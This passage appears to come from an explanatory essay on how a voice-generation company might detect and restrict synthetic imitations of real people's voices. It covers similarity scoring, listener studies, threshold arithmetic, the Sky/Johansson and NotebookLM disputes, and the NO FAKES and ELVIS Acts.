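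Greene came forward because people who knew his voice noticed a resemblance, so he was not a random choice either. Millions of people have used NotebookLM, and even a voice designed without any target would probably remind some of them of a particular broadcaster. The Inquirer reports that users have also named the podcaster Leo Laporte and *Armchair Expert*, which Dax Shepard and Monica Padman host. Running the same software on Laporte and Shepard would be an obvious check. If either scored 55%, Greene's 53–60% would be much weaker evidence of imitation.

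An expert could convert the score into a likelihood ratio by making several hundred synthetic voices with a system like Google's, each based on a known presenter. The expert would compare each voice with other recordings of its presenter, to see how often genuine copies score 53–60%, and with recordings of other suitable presenters, to see how often such scores occur by coincidence. If the densities were 1.2 for copies and 0.3 for coincidences, the ratio would be 4, which is modest support for Greene. The expert would then have to validate the method on voices that weren't used to calibrate it.

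The actor's recordings would be more useful still. If the synthetic host scored 85% against the actor and 55% against Greene, Google's account would look much stronger. But the comparison couldn't show whether Google had picked that actor because he sounded like Greene. Evidence of that would have to come from casting notes or witnesses.

Under *Midler*, California's statute covers only a person's actual voice, so Greene's statutory claim might be weaker if Google used an actor's voice. His common-law claim could survive if Google deliberately had the actor imitate him. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Greene doesn't necessarily have to prove that Google trained on his voice or that the two voices are identical. Greene would have to show that enough listeners assume the voice is his to affect his reputation or his opportunities to profit from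 his voice.

There is some evidence of that. Mike Pesca, a podcast host who used to work with Greene, said he immediately thought of him on hearing NotebookLM, and a reviewer for the journalism institute Poynter wrote that the host sounded "eerily like" him. But Pesca knows Greene personally, and both anecdotes come from people who noticed the likeness. Nobody has reported how many of Greene's regular listeners heard the host and were not reminded of anyone. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, suggested that a jury might instead hear an "archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery". A test on a large sample of presenters could support or undermine his suggestion by measuring how common the resemblance is.

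### Same source and recognisable resemblance

A forensic examiner usually tries to establish who produced a voice, while an imitation constraint mainly concerns whether people would recognise the protected person in it. For example, an examiner could have correctly concluded that Ula Hedwig, not Bette Midler, sang in Ford's commercial, and Midler would still have won her lawsuit.

| How the synthetic voice came about | Is Nora the source? | Would people who know her recognise her? |
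|---|---|---|
| Someone cloned her recordings | Yes | Usually, but perhaps not if the clone is poor |
| An actor who sounds like her licensed his or her own voice | No | Often |
| Someone designed a voice with no target | No | Occasionally, by chance |

Even a perfect test of source would therefore clear a licensed actor whom all of Nora's listeners mistake for her. Whether the company should block that actor's voice depends on how the rule treats innocent sound-alikes. The test would also flag a clone too garbled for anyone to recognise, though Nora might still reasonably object to the clone because someone used her recordings without permission.

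"Same speaker" also fits synthetic speech poorly as a hypothesis, since Nora never spoke the words. An examiner would have to replace it with something like "the system copied a recording of Nora" and then choose an innocent explanation to compare it with. Suppose a clip scores 0.70 against her, and the density at that score is 2 for clones of Nora, 1 for voices based on actors who sound like her, and 0.02 for voices designed with no target. The score is then strong evidence for copying over a voice designed with no target (a ratio of 100), but very weak evidence for copying over a voice based on a sound-alike actor (a ratio of 2).

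An examiner also can't safely reuse a formula fitted to human recordings for synthetic speech. The Inquirer notes that people mostly use voice-comparison software on real human voices. Yang and colleagues call for explicit tests of how well speaker-recognition systems work on synthetic speech. Kato's experiments with voice actors suggest why such tests are needed, since many clones scored below a threshold set on real speech.

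Suppose that at a score of 0.55 the density is 0.1 for pairs of real recordings by one speaker, 1.5 for clones paired with the person they copy, and 0.5 for unrelated voices. An examiner who used the pairs of real recordings would calculate a ratio of 0.2 and report that the evidence favoured a different source. With the clone pairs, the ratio would be 3, which favours a copy. The error could also go the other way, since ZONOS3-Mini's clones sometimes outscored real recordings. To calculate a usable ratio for cloned speech, an examiner therefore needs test clones from the suspected system or one very like it.

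Nora's company could use the same mathematics with hypotheses about recognition. H₁ would be that most people who know Nora would name her when they heard the clip, and H₂ that most would not. The company would calibrate the ratio on listeners' answers rather than on facts about who was cloned.

Suppose the company plays 200 synthetic voices to people who know Nora, and most of the listeners name her for 80 of the voices. Of those 80 voices, 24 (30%) have similarity scores between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with six (5%) of the other 120. A score in that range is then six times as probable for a voice that listeners would recognise as Nora's as for one they wouldn't. The company could apply that ratio to a new clip without knowing whether the voice was a clone, an actor's or a designed one, provided the 200 test voices included all three kinds.

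## Setting a similarity threshold

An imitation constraint is meant to stop people from mistaking an output for Nora, so its threshold should be based on listeners' judgments. A listening test can supply that threshold only if listeners agree reasonably well with one another and the encoder's scores correlate with their judgments. Recent experiments suggest that both conditions are only partly met.

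### How often people take a clone for its target

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with the commercial service ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time.

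*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found clones less convincing. Its 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 American public figures with other real recordings and with clones from a different commercial system. They judged a clone and its real source to be different people in 41% of answers.

| What listeners compared | "Same" in Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same" in Tang and Groh (all answers) |
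|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the real recordings. The speakers in the ElevenLabs experiment answered prompts through one web application, so their clips had a lot in common. Tang and Groh took theirs from separate interviews and podcasts, and almost a third of the time listeners failed to recognize two real clips as the same person. In both experiments, listeners accepted a clone about 85% as often as a genuine recording. A company therefore shouldn't require nearly all listeners to identify the voice as Nora's before it counts an output as an imitation, because real recordings of Nora might fail that test.

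Tang and Groh also blended pairs of cloned voices in different proportions. When the reference speaker contributed at most 10% of the blend, 24% of answers were "same". This rose to 37% for blends near half and half, and to 50% when she contributed more than 90%. On average, there was no point at which a voice suddenly became someone else's, so the company has to decide what share of listeners is enough.

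### Listeners who know the voice

In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener couldn't pick the reference speaker's name from a list of four. Nora's mother and regular audiobook listeners would know her voice much better. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may fool strangers without convincing people who know the speaker well, but its experiments used only unfamiliar voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes some contrary evidence from an earlier study, in which people who knew a professor judged a clone of the professor's voice correctly only 37% of the time.

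Hayashi's experiment with 798 regular viewers of a streamer shows more clearly what familiarity does. Kato reports its results as a sensitivity, d′, which measures how well listeners separate matching pairs from non-matching ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of same-speaker pairs that listeners call "same", and F is the share of different-speaker pairs that they call "same". The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means listeners do no better than guessing, and a negative d′ means they call different-speaker pairs "same" more often than they do same-speaker pairs.

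The viewers had a d′ of 0.46 when a pair included the streamer's voice, and −0.71 when they knew neither voice. With the streamer's voice included, they accepted 56% of the false pairs and, judging by the d′ and Kato's statistic for how readily people answer "same", about 73% of the genuine ones. Familiarity made them better at the task, but they also tended to hear the voice they knew. A panel of Nora's fans might therefore catch more imitations than strangers would, but also accuse more innocent sound-alikes.

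The pairs were difficult because they used acted voices, and one actor playing two characters can sound like two people. Encoders still easily distinguished same-speaker pairs, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.47, from different-speaker pairs, which had a similarity of 0.18.

Listeners' language can also affect similarity scores. In *The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* (2023), Japanese and English listeners scored how closely converted singing voices resembled their targets. The two groups' scores were highly correlated (0.98 in one task and 0.92 in the other), so they mostly agreed on which voices were closest, but English listeners tended to give higher scores. With a fixed threshold of, say, three out of four, the English panel would find more imitations.

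So "listeners would recognise her" is undefined until a rule specifies which listeners, as Kato also concludes. For Nora, the company might choose people who have heard at least ten hours of her narration and count her as recognised if half of them name her. It should ask them who is speaking without first playing a real clip of Nora, because somebody who hears a clone in an advertisement has only a memory of her voice, whereas the experiments above let people compare two clips.

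### How well scores follow listeners

Tang and Groh compared the cosine scores of eleven speech models with their listeners' answers. The best model, an encoder called Resemblyzer, explained 61% of the variation that any model could have explained, after allowing for chance differences between listeners. It also matched the majority verdict on 79% of pairs, and 72% of individual listeners matched it less often than that.

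Resemblyzer is not especially good at telling speakers apart. Its equal error rate on the same recordings was 12%, while four other encoders had rates below 2% but matched listeners' judgments no better. If Nora's company chose its encoder from a speaker-recognition leaderboard, it would be selecting for the wrong ability. An encoder can tell two people apart by a difference that no listener notices, and a ban on recognisable imitation should ignore such differences.

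The company also can't read a score as the percentage of listeners who would answer "same". Resemblyzer's scores differed from the actual percentage by 34 points on average, mostly because the scores were too high. Fitting a curve to listeners' answers corrects most of this, but the company has to use answers about synthetic voices. Tang and Groh found that, for every model, a line fitted to real recordings predicted too many "same" answers for synthetic voices with high scores. Even a line fitted to the synthetic voices explained only 38% of the variation in listeners' answers to them. Some of the remaining variation was chance, because most of those pairs of voices had only about ten answers each.

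### Kato's test on voice actors

Kato tested similarity scores on 1,168 Japanese voice actors, who do the same job as Nora. The recordings came mostly from demo reels that the actors' agencies had published, and totaled about 63 hours in clips of three to four seconds. For each clip, the software found the most similar other clip in the collection, and a match to a different actor counted as a misidentification. The test was closed-set, like Kersta's, because the right actor was always in the collection.

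Kato compared eight encoders, two combinations of encoders, and several ways of rescoring their results. The rescoring method in the table below learns which differences between embeddings usually separate two speakers and which occur between clips of the same speaker. The table gives misidentification rates for 497 of the actors.

| Encoder | Cosine alone | With rescoring | With rescoring, across recordings |
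|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, trained on English speech | 11.3% | 9.0% | 25.8% |
| Four encoders combined | 3.9% | 2.6% | 13.0% |
| animeva, trained on Japanese voice actors | 1.6% | 1.4% | 13.9% |

Kato's headline figure is 2.6% for the combination, although animeva did better on that test. In the last column, the software could match an actor only with clips from a different source file, so it couldn't benefit from a shared microphone, room or performance. Errors rose sharply and animeva lost its lead. This column is more relevant to Nora because someone who imitates her will usually want her voice in a new setting.

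The range of each actor's performances explains much of the difficulty. By one measure of error, the voice actors were about 23 times harder to identify than professional speakers who read sentences neutrally. When Kato added whispering, falsetto and more varied sentences to the comparison group, the ratio fell to 2.6. Kato also describes an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues in which ten female voice actors each performed five character styles. An encoder's equal error rate was 2.6% for clips in the same style and 25.1% for clips in different styles.

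Kato tried storing eight references per actor, which for Nora could include one for narration and one for her villain, and found almost no improvement. With animeva, the software recognised 67.5% of one system's clones whether it had one reference or eight. Extra references make a clone more likely to match its target, but they also make other people's voices more likely to match, so the threshold has to rise.

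### Missed clones and accused bystanders

Kato then cloned some of the actors and compared each clone with a roster of about 1,100, using the threshold at which the two error rates were equal for real recordings.

With the English-trained encoder, the software missed 32% of the clones of roster actors made by one system, Seed-VC, and 49% of those made by another, Irodori-TTS. Yet the threshold was also too low for people outside the roster. Kato cloned 65 freelance actors who weren't on it, and 54% of their Seed-VC clones and 46% of their Irodori-TTS clones scored above the threshold for a roster actor they weren't cloned from.

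The freelancers' real recordings matched somebody on the roster 49% of the time, so cloning did not cause most of those false matches. Many freelancers resembled someone on the roster, as the customer who sounds like Nora does, because the roster was large and full of trained voices.

Clones of people on the roster could also match the wrong actor. The next table shows the results for the Seed-VC clones as Kato raised the threshold. The left column gives the rate of false matches between real recordings at each threshold.

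| False matches on real recordings | ECAPA-TDNN: missed | ECAPA-TDNN: wrong actor | animeva: missed | animeva: wrong actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to missed matches | 32% | 19.0% | 18% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 65% | 5.4% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 73% | 2.1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 86% | 0.3% | 43% | 0.0% |

Moving the threshold doesn't change any output's score, so it can only trade one kind of error for the other. Reducing both errors at once requires changing the scores so that those of clones and bystanders overlap less.

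The encoder trained on voice actors missed fewer clones than ECAPA-TDNN at every threshold in the table and made fewer false matches. For freelancers outside the roster, false matches fell from about half of the clones to between 14% and 18%. That rate would still be far too high for a filter that blocks outputs automatically.

Using animeva also largely removed the difference in error rates between women and men. ECAPA-TDNN misidentified 24.5% of clips by female actors and 6.3% of clips by male actors, while animeva misidentified 2.1% and 2.9%. The size of ECAPA-TDNN's gap depends partly on how many women and men were on the roster, but the gap also appeared when Kato looked at narration and dialogue separately. Nora's company could therefore find a filter's average error rate acceptable even if the filter worked poorly for Nora.

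According to Kato, animeva's developer reportedly trained it on clips from commercial games without the actors' consent, and Kato doesn't recommend deploying it. A company that wanted the same benefit would have to train its own encoder on recordings from actors who consented.

A cheaper improvement may be to store clones as references. Kato found that clones of the same actor closely resemble one another, and that a clone's nearest neighbour was another clone of that actor at least 95% of the time. As a group, however, clones score differently from real speech, which helps explain why so many fell below a threshold set on real recordings. With Nora's permission, her company could use its own model to make several hundred clones of her and compare new outputs with those. Kato recommends a correction of this kind but did not test a complete system. The correction would probably work best for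 the company's own model, because the difference between real and cloned speech varied between synthesisers.

Kato's exact percentages won't carry over to English audiobooks. The study used one language, very short clips and no leading commercial synthesiser. The clones also copied some of the recordings that the software used as references, which probably made the clones easier to catch. Nobody tried to design a clone that would evade the filter, as a determined user might. The trade-off should still apply to any group whose voices overlap.

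### Voices designed from text

Kato also generated 60 voices from 15 written descriptions, without any reference recording, and compared them with the roster. Seven matched an actor according to animeva, and ten did according to ECAPA-TDNN. The ten scored higher than a typical pair of real clips from the same actor, so nobody could have distinguished them from real matches by score alone.

Coincidence seems a more likely explanation for the matches than the model reproducing those actors' voices from its training data. The matches were spread over many actors, and the two encoders flagged none of the same voices. If the model had copied a particular actor, both encoders should have flagged the voice. Kato couldn't rule out copying, however, because the model's developer hasn't disclosed the training data.

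Because the encoders disagreed, a company that blocked a voice only when both matched it to the same person would have cleared all 60 voices. But it would also release any clone that either encoder missed. The sample was small, and the uncertainty range for ECAPA-TDNN's false matches is 3% to 33% of designed voices, so the two encoders might well agree on some false matches in a larger test.

### The arithmetic of 1,000 protected people

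If f is the false-match rate for one comparison and N is the number of people on the list, an innocent voice's chance of at least one false match is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

This assumes that the comparisons are independent. The table applies it to a list of 1,000 people, almost exactly the size of the company's list, and to a day on which customers generate 100,000 clips that don't imitate anyone.

| False-match rate per comparison | Innocent clips that match someone | Innocent clips flagged per day |
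|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 63,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 9,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |

A false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 would be fine if Nora were the only person on the list, but with 1,000 people it would make the service unusable. Even at one in a million, most flags could be wrong. If customers made 20 real imitations that day and the filter caught 15 of them, only 15 of about 115 flags would be correct.

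Real comparisons aren't independent, because voices come in clusters. When Kato cloned the freelancers outside the roster, an average of about five innocent actors per clone scored above the threshold with ECAPA-TDNN. If those matches had been independent, about 99% of the clones would have matched someone. Only about half did, so those clones must have matched about ten actors each on average. With animeva, matches were rarer and the independence formula came close to the observed rate.

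Clustering can make the formula overstate how many people a filter affects, but it also means the filter blocks the same people repeatedly. A customer whose voice resembles those of ten people on the list will set off the filter nearly every time she uses her own voice, so counting blocked customers makes more sense than counting blocked clips.

The list will also grow, which makes false matches more likely. In Kato's closed-set test, ECAPA-TDNN misidentified about 7% of clips with 100 actors in the collection and roughly twice that with the full roster. To keep its overall rate of false matches steady as the list grows from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the company has to make a false match about ten times less likely in each comparison. That requires a stricter threshold, which will miss more imitations of Nora and everyone else already on the list, though each added person makes only a slight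 difference.

A rate of one in a million is also hard to verify. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is no higher, the company would need about three million independent comparisons with no false matches. Kato's 1,168 actors form only about 680,000 pairs, and those pairs aren't independent because each actor appears in more than a thousand of them.

### A separate threshold for each person

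A single threshold leads to different error rates for different people when some voices are more common than others. Kato applied one ECAPA-TDNN threshold to every actor and found that 47% had a false-match rate above 20%, and 63% had a missed-match rate above 20%. The best threshold ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across actors.

The company could set each person's threshold by comparing her voice with a large set of background voices. Suppose it has 100,000 of them and allows ten to match each protected person, a rate of 1 in 10,000. Nora has an unusual voice, and only ten background voices score above 0.62 against hers, so her threshold is 0.62. The schoolteacher on the list has a more ordinary voice, so her threshold is higher, at 0.74. If someone clones both women and each clone scores 0.70 against the original voice, the company will block Nora's clone and release the teacher's.

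Equal false-match rates give ordinary voices less protection. The company could instead equalise missed matches by lowering the teacher's threshold to 0.68, but it would then block many more customers who sound like her. Equal false-match rates are probably the better default, because resemblance to a common voice is weaker evidence of imitation. But the company should tell the teacher that it will miss more imitations of her than of Nora.

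The background voices have to resemble those of the company's customers. If most of the background voices are men's, few will score highly against Nora's, and her threshold will be too low for a service that many women use. The company will also have to reset every threshold whenever it changes its encoder.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

The software can refer uncertain cases to human reviewers. In Kato's closed-set test, ECAPA-TDNN was least reliable when the two highest-scoring actors had nearly equal scores. Setting aside the half of the clips with the narrowest gaps cut the error rate from 13.3% for all clips to 4.4% for the rest. At those rates, the software would decide 500 of every 1,000 clips and get 22 wrong. Reviewers would handle the other 500, including about 111 that the software would have got wrong.

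A large service could not review half of all clips. In practice, the company would use two thresholds, releasing clips below the lower one, blocking those above the higher one, and reviewing those in between.

Those thresholds should depend on what each mistake costs. Suppose wrongly blocking a customer costs a company $20, releasing an imitation costs it $180, and a review costs $1. If p is the probability that an output is an imitation, releasing it has an expected cost of 180p, and blocking it has an expected cost of 20(1 − p). If reviewers are always right, a review is the cheapest option whenever p is between about 0.6% and 95%. Without reviewers, the company should block anything above 10%, the probability at which releasing and blocking have the same expected cost. To apply these cutoffs to a similarity score, the company would first have to convert the score into a probability using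 a likelihood ratio and prior odds.

Reviewers aren't always right. In Tang and Groh's experiment, individual listeners agreed with the majority of the others 73% of the time on average, so a single reviewer would often be no better than the software. If five reviewers voted and their mistakes were independent, the panel would agree with a larger group about 87% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because almost everyone misjudges some pairs of voices. Five reviews also cost five times as much as one, so fewer cases would be worth reviewing.

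Review also takes time. A publisher can wait an hour for an audiobook chapter, but a customer using a synthetic voice on a live phone call can't wait. The company therefore has to block or release live speech immediately, and can only flag the call for someone to check afterwards.

The threshold for flagging can be much lower than the one for blocking, since an innocent customer may never notice being flagged. The company might block at 0.80, flag at 0.65 and keep a record of everything flagged. Thirty flagged clips from one account that all resemble Nora and come from different uploaded recordings are much stronger evidence than any single score. Thirty clips made from the same recording would add little, because their errors would mostly be the same.

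Kato concludes that similarity scores can support human review but shouldn't trigger takedowns or licensing penalties by themselves. That is right for any decision that amounts to an accusation. Refusing to generate a clip is less serious, because a customer who only wanted a pleasant narrator can pick another voice. The company can reasonably block clips with very high scores automatically, as long as customers who were using their own voices can appeal.

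### Faces

Face matching usually allows much stricter thresholds than would be realistic for a four-second voice clip. With clear, front-facing photographs, good face-recognition software can operate at around one false match in a million comparisons and still recognise most people. A face changes with age, lighting and angle, but Nora can't reshape hers for each role as she can her voice. Identical twins and close relatives can still cause false matches, and error rates can differ between demographic groups, as they did for voices.

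Generated pictures also create problems that a voice clip usually doesn't. A cartoon of Nora may be obvious to her friends but get a low similarity score, because engineers train most face encoders on photographs. A blurred or half-turned face in a realistic picture can also score low. One picture can also contain many faces, and the company has to compare each one with everyone on its list. A stadium scene with 50 visible faces requires 50,050 comparisons for 1,001 protected people. At one false match per million comparisons, and again assuming independence, about 5% of such scenes would produce at least one false match.

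## Judging by intent, knowledge or outcome

A score above the threshold shows that an output resembles Nora but not why, and her company has to decide whether the reason matters. An outcome standard prohibits the resemblance itself, while an intent standard prohibits it only if someone meant to imitate her. A rule can also depend on what someone knew about the resemblance, or on whether recordings of Nora helped to cause it.

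### Four standards and their evidence

| Standard | What someone has to prove | Useful evidence | What the company must do in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate imitation | Somebody meant the output to sound like Nora | Casting notes, prompts, messages between staff | Tell staff not to imitate her and refuse requests that name her |
| Knowledge or wilful blindness | Somebody knew the output imitated her without permission, or avoided finding out | Complaints, legal notices, internal test results | Read complaints and act on them |
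| Derivation | Recordings of Nora causally shaped the output | Uploaded recordings, training records, experiments on the model | Record where every voice came from |
| Outcome alone | The output resembles her closely enough | Listening tests, similarity scores | Compare every output with her voice before release |

Deliberate imitation, knowledge and derivation each add a requirement to the resemblance, so they prohibit less than an outcome standard does.

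A rule based on intent or knowledge also has to specify whose intent or knowledge counts. In *Midler* and *Waits*, an advertising agency chose whom to imitate and hired the imitator. With speech software, the company may only supply the model, while the customer alone intends the imitation. If the rule applies only to the company's intent, a customer can upload one of Nora's audiobooks and clone her voice without breaking the rule.

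Knowledge comes in degrees. Suppose Nora emails the company a link to a clip that imitates her. A manager who listens and recognises her has actual knowledge. A manager who tells staff to stop opening emails from voice actors is wilfully blind. If the email sits unread because nobody set up the inbox properly, the company is careless, and only a stricter rule would hold it liable. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, adopted such a rule in one clause by replacing "had knowledge" with "had knowledge or reasonably should have known".

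An output derives from Nora's recordings if it would have sounded less like her without them. This is easy to show if a customer uploaded a recording of her, but much harder if her audiobooks were among millions of training files. Kim and colleagues found that a model can clone a speaker almost as well without having trained on her voice. Nora's audiobooks could therefore be in the training data and have had almost no effect on a clone, so a derivation rule has to specify how large an effect counts.

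### The dispute over Sky

OpenAI added five voices to ChatGPT in September 2023, including one called Sky. On 13 May 2024 it demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, and many people thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, the actress who voiced a computer operating system in the 2013 film *Her*.

NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) reports Johansson's account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to license her voice in September 2023, and she declined. She said he asked again two days before the launch, and the company unveiled the product before they could talk. She also said that even her closest friends couldn't tell Sky, the ChatGPT voice, from hers. On the day of the launch, Altman posted a single word on X, "her". Johansson's lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made the voice.

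OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) describes a casting process that began before Altman approached Johansson. The call went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team picked 14 actors for its initial list, and OpenAI recorded the final five in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September and proposed adding her as a sixth voice. He said Sky's voice belonged to another actress and "was never intended to resemble" Johansson's. OpenAI paused the voice on 19 May 2024, four days after it began discussing Johansson's concerns with her team.

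Both sides agree that Altman approached Johansson twice and that she turned down his first offer. They disagree about whether this had anything to do with Sky.

OpenAI's stated principle, that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice", was an intent standard. The public evidence about casting mostly supports the company. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* draws on interviews and on documents that OpenAI supplied. The casting flyer asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had warm, engaging, charismatic voices. The Sky actor's agent said that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actor. OpenAI recorded Sky before it asked Johansson, whereas Midler's imitator got the job after Midler refused.

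But an actor may not know why a company chose her. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Altman privately suggested Johansson as an inspiration. OpenAI says he left the casting to its technology chief, Mira Murati, who told NPR she had to look up what Johansson sounded like. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told The Washington Post that Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson counted against the company and that it would have to explain them.

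The casting records also cover only 2023. OpenAI says its actors later did more work for GPT-4o's voice capabilities, and the voice in the 2024 demonstration struck many people as flirtatious. Any instructions about how Sky should sound in that version would be better evidence of intent than the original flyer, because OpenAI would have given them after Johansson refused.

OpenAI knew by 15 May that Johansson objected. If the rule required prompt action after a complaint, four days was probably quick enough. Altman's post suggests he had already connected the product with *Her*, but it doesn't prove he had noticed a vocal resemblance, because a talking assistant would remind people of the film with almost any voice.

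The evidence about where Sky's voice came from is better. The Washington Post listened to brief recordings of the actor's first voice test and reported that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. That makes her the obvious source, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-4o was also trained on Johansson's films. Only OpenAI's training records could show whether it was.

The outcome is harder to judge than the public reaction suggested. At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University used several AI models to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, so about a dozen were at least as close. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer to Sky than Johansson. Sky was slightly higher-pitched, less breathy and more expressive than Johansson, but their estimated vocal tract lengths were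 identical. The researchers concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". Another expert found no match between Sky and Johansson's real voice, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024).

If OpenAI had set a threshold low enough to block Sky as an imitation of Johansson, it might well have blocked Sky as an imitation of Hathaway and Russell too. The company would then have needed permission from all three actresses to use another woman's natural voice.

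### A licensed actor who sounds like Nora

Suppose Nora's company hires an actor, Dana, clones her voice with her consent and sells it as a stock voice. Dana uses her natural speaking voice, but Nora's regular listeners think they are hearing Nora. Google describes a similar origin for the NotebookLM host voice that David Greene says imitates him.

The stock voice breaks an outcome rule, but not a derivation rule if all the relevant recordings are Dana's. Whether it counts as deliberate imitation depends on why the company picked Dana, and the auditions could provide evidence of that. Suppose 400 women auditioned, and an expert scores each audition for similarity to Nora's voice. If Dana ranks second, the probability that a random pick would rank that high is 2 in 400, or 0.5%.

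That would look suspicious, but the company may simply have wanted a low, dry, slightly hoarse narrator. Everyone on the shortlist would then tend to sound like Nora. A fairer test would compare Dana with the rest of the shortlist. If they all sound like Nora, the expert should look at who wrote the casting brief and what that person had been listening to.

A knowledge rule works well until Nora writes to complain. The company then knows that the voice is Dana's and that some people mistake it for Nora's. If "imitation" means resemblance, Nora's letter turns the knowledge rule into an outcome rule, and Dana may lose the work even though nobody copied anyone. If "imitation" means copying, the company can keep selling the voice. The rule therefore has to specify whether the company must know of a resemblance or of copying.

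### A description that leads to Nora

Suppose two customers ask for "a low, slightly hoarse Irish woman, dry and unhurried". Neither mentions Nora or uploads a recording. One wants a narrator for a ghost story, while the other wants Nora's voice and has worked out how to describe it. Both get the same voice, and people who know Nora recognise it.

Only the second customer breaks a rule against deliberate imitation, but the company may be unable to tell the two apart. Their earlier attempts might help. If one customer's successive voices score 0.41, 0.53, 0.64 and 0.74 for similarity to Nora, he may be trying to imitate her, or he may only want a hoarser voice, which would also raise the scores. The company should check whether the voices also moved closer to other hoarse narrators. If only the similarity to Nora rose, that would be much better evidence of deliberate imitation.

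There may be no human intent behind the imitation. Perhaps the training data contained few hoarse Irish women, so the model learned to produce a voice close to Nora's when given that description. Nobody at the company decided this, and neither customer could have known it.

To test for derivation, the company could train a second copy of the model without Nora's recordings and use each copy to generate 1,000 voices from the same description. If 60 voices from the original model matched Nora's and 55 from the second did, her recordings probably made little difference. If only five from the second did, her recordings mattered a great deal. Retraining a large model for every complaint would be far too expensive, so the company could do this only with small models or for unusually important disputes. Kato's experiment with designed voices suggests that coincidental matches are common, at least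 with some encoders and thresholds.

An outcome rule blocks the voice for both customers. The ghost-story writer loses very little, since he can choose another narrator, but Dana could lose her job because she can't change her natural voice. It therefore makes sense to apply an outcome standard to designed voices and a more forgiving standard to the voices of real, consenting people.

### How the NO FAKES Act combines the standards

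The committee's version of the U.S. Senate bill starts with the outcome. A digital replica has to be "readily identifiable" as a particular person, but nobody has to prove that the software used that person's recordings. The bill also has a notice or knowledge requirement that depends on who made the replica public.

For sites that host users' uploads, and for other registered services when a third party supplied the material, the requirement is a valid notice, a court order, or a deliberate effort to avoid receiving either. Everyone else must actually know that the material is an unauthorised replica, or wilfully avoid knowing. The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn summarises the rule for platforms as one of knowledge, but a platform can receive a valid notice without knowing that the material is unauthorised. For example, it may receive a valid notice about Nora, sincerely believe that she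 is mistaken, and leave the clip up. If a court later agrees with Nora, the platform has met the notice condition despite that belief.

Nora's general request, "never imitate me", wouldn't count as notice under the bill, because a notice has to identify particular material and give enough information to find it. The company's voluntary promise goes further than the bill because it covers clips that Nora has never heard.

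Companies that aren't "online services" under the bill escape liability if they remove a replica as soon as feasible after learning about it. Online services have no general duty to monitor, although some must look for later copies of a clip they have removed. The bill also provides that voluntarily using a tool to remove content doesn't by itself give a company actual knowledge of a violation. Without that provision, running a similarity filter could increase a company's legal risk. But if a company flags clips at a lower threshold and logs them without removing any, a lawyer for Nora would want to see that log, and it's unclear how far the provision protects the company.

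Intent mostly affects the size of the award. A court can add punitive damages for wilful conduct if the defendant acted with malice or fraud, knew the conduct was unlawful, or avoided finding out whether it was.

The bill has no express exception for a licensed actor's natural voice. If listeners readily identify Dana's stock voice as Nora's, the company would have to argue that it lacked knowledge or that the resemblance was purely coincidental. The coincidence provision would not have helped OpenAI against Johansson, because she is famous and her voice has commercial value. A disclaimer that any resemblance is accidental doesn't count as evidence of coincidence.

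### Liability for tools

The NO FAKES Act treats a company that supplies voice-cloning software differently from someone who publishes a clone. It makes a supplier liable for a product or service in any of three situations:

- The supplier primarily designed it to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals".
- It has only limited commercially significant use apart from making them.
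- The supplier, or someone working with the supplier's knowledge, markets it for making them.

The supplier must also know that the product fits one of these descriptions, or wilfully avoid knowing. Suppliers of other tools aren't liable, directly or secondarily, for replicas merely because they provided the tool. Nora's company could therefore sell a general cloning service with no filter and probably wouldn't be liable for what its customers publish.

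The single test in Tennessee's ELVIS Act is whether a tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce the photograph, voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual", and the supplier knows that making this material available is unauthorised. Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws, notes that this liability doesn't depend on a commercial context. A hobbyist who gives away a model of Nora's voice could be liable.

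The table assumes that the supplier knows Nora hasn't given permission.

| Product | NO FAKES Act | ELVIS Act |
|---|---|---|
| A general voice-cloning service | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| A model built only to speak as Nora | Covered | Covered |
| A general service advertised with "Make Nora read anything" | Probably covered, because of the marketing | Unclear, because its main function is general |
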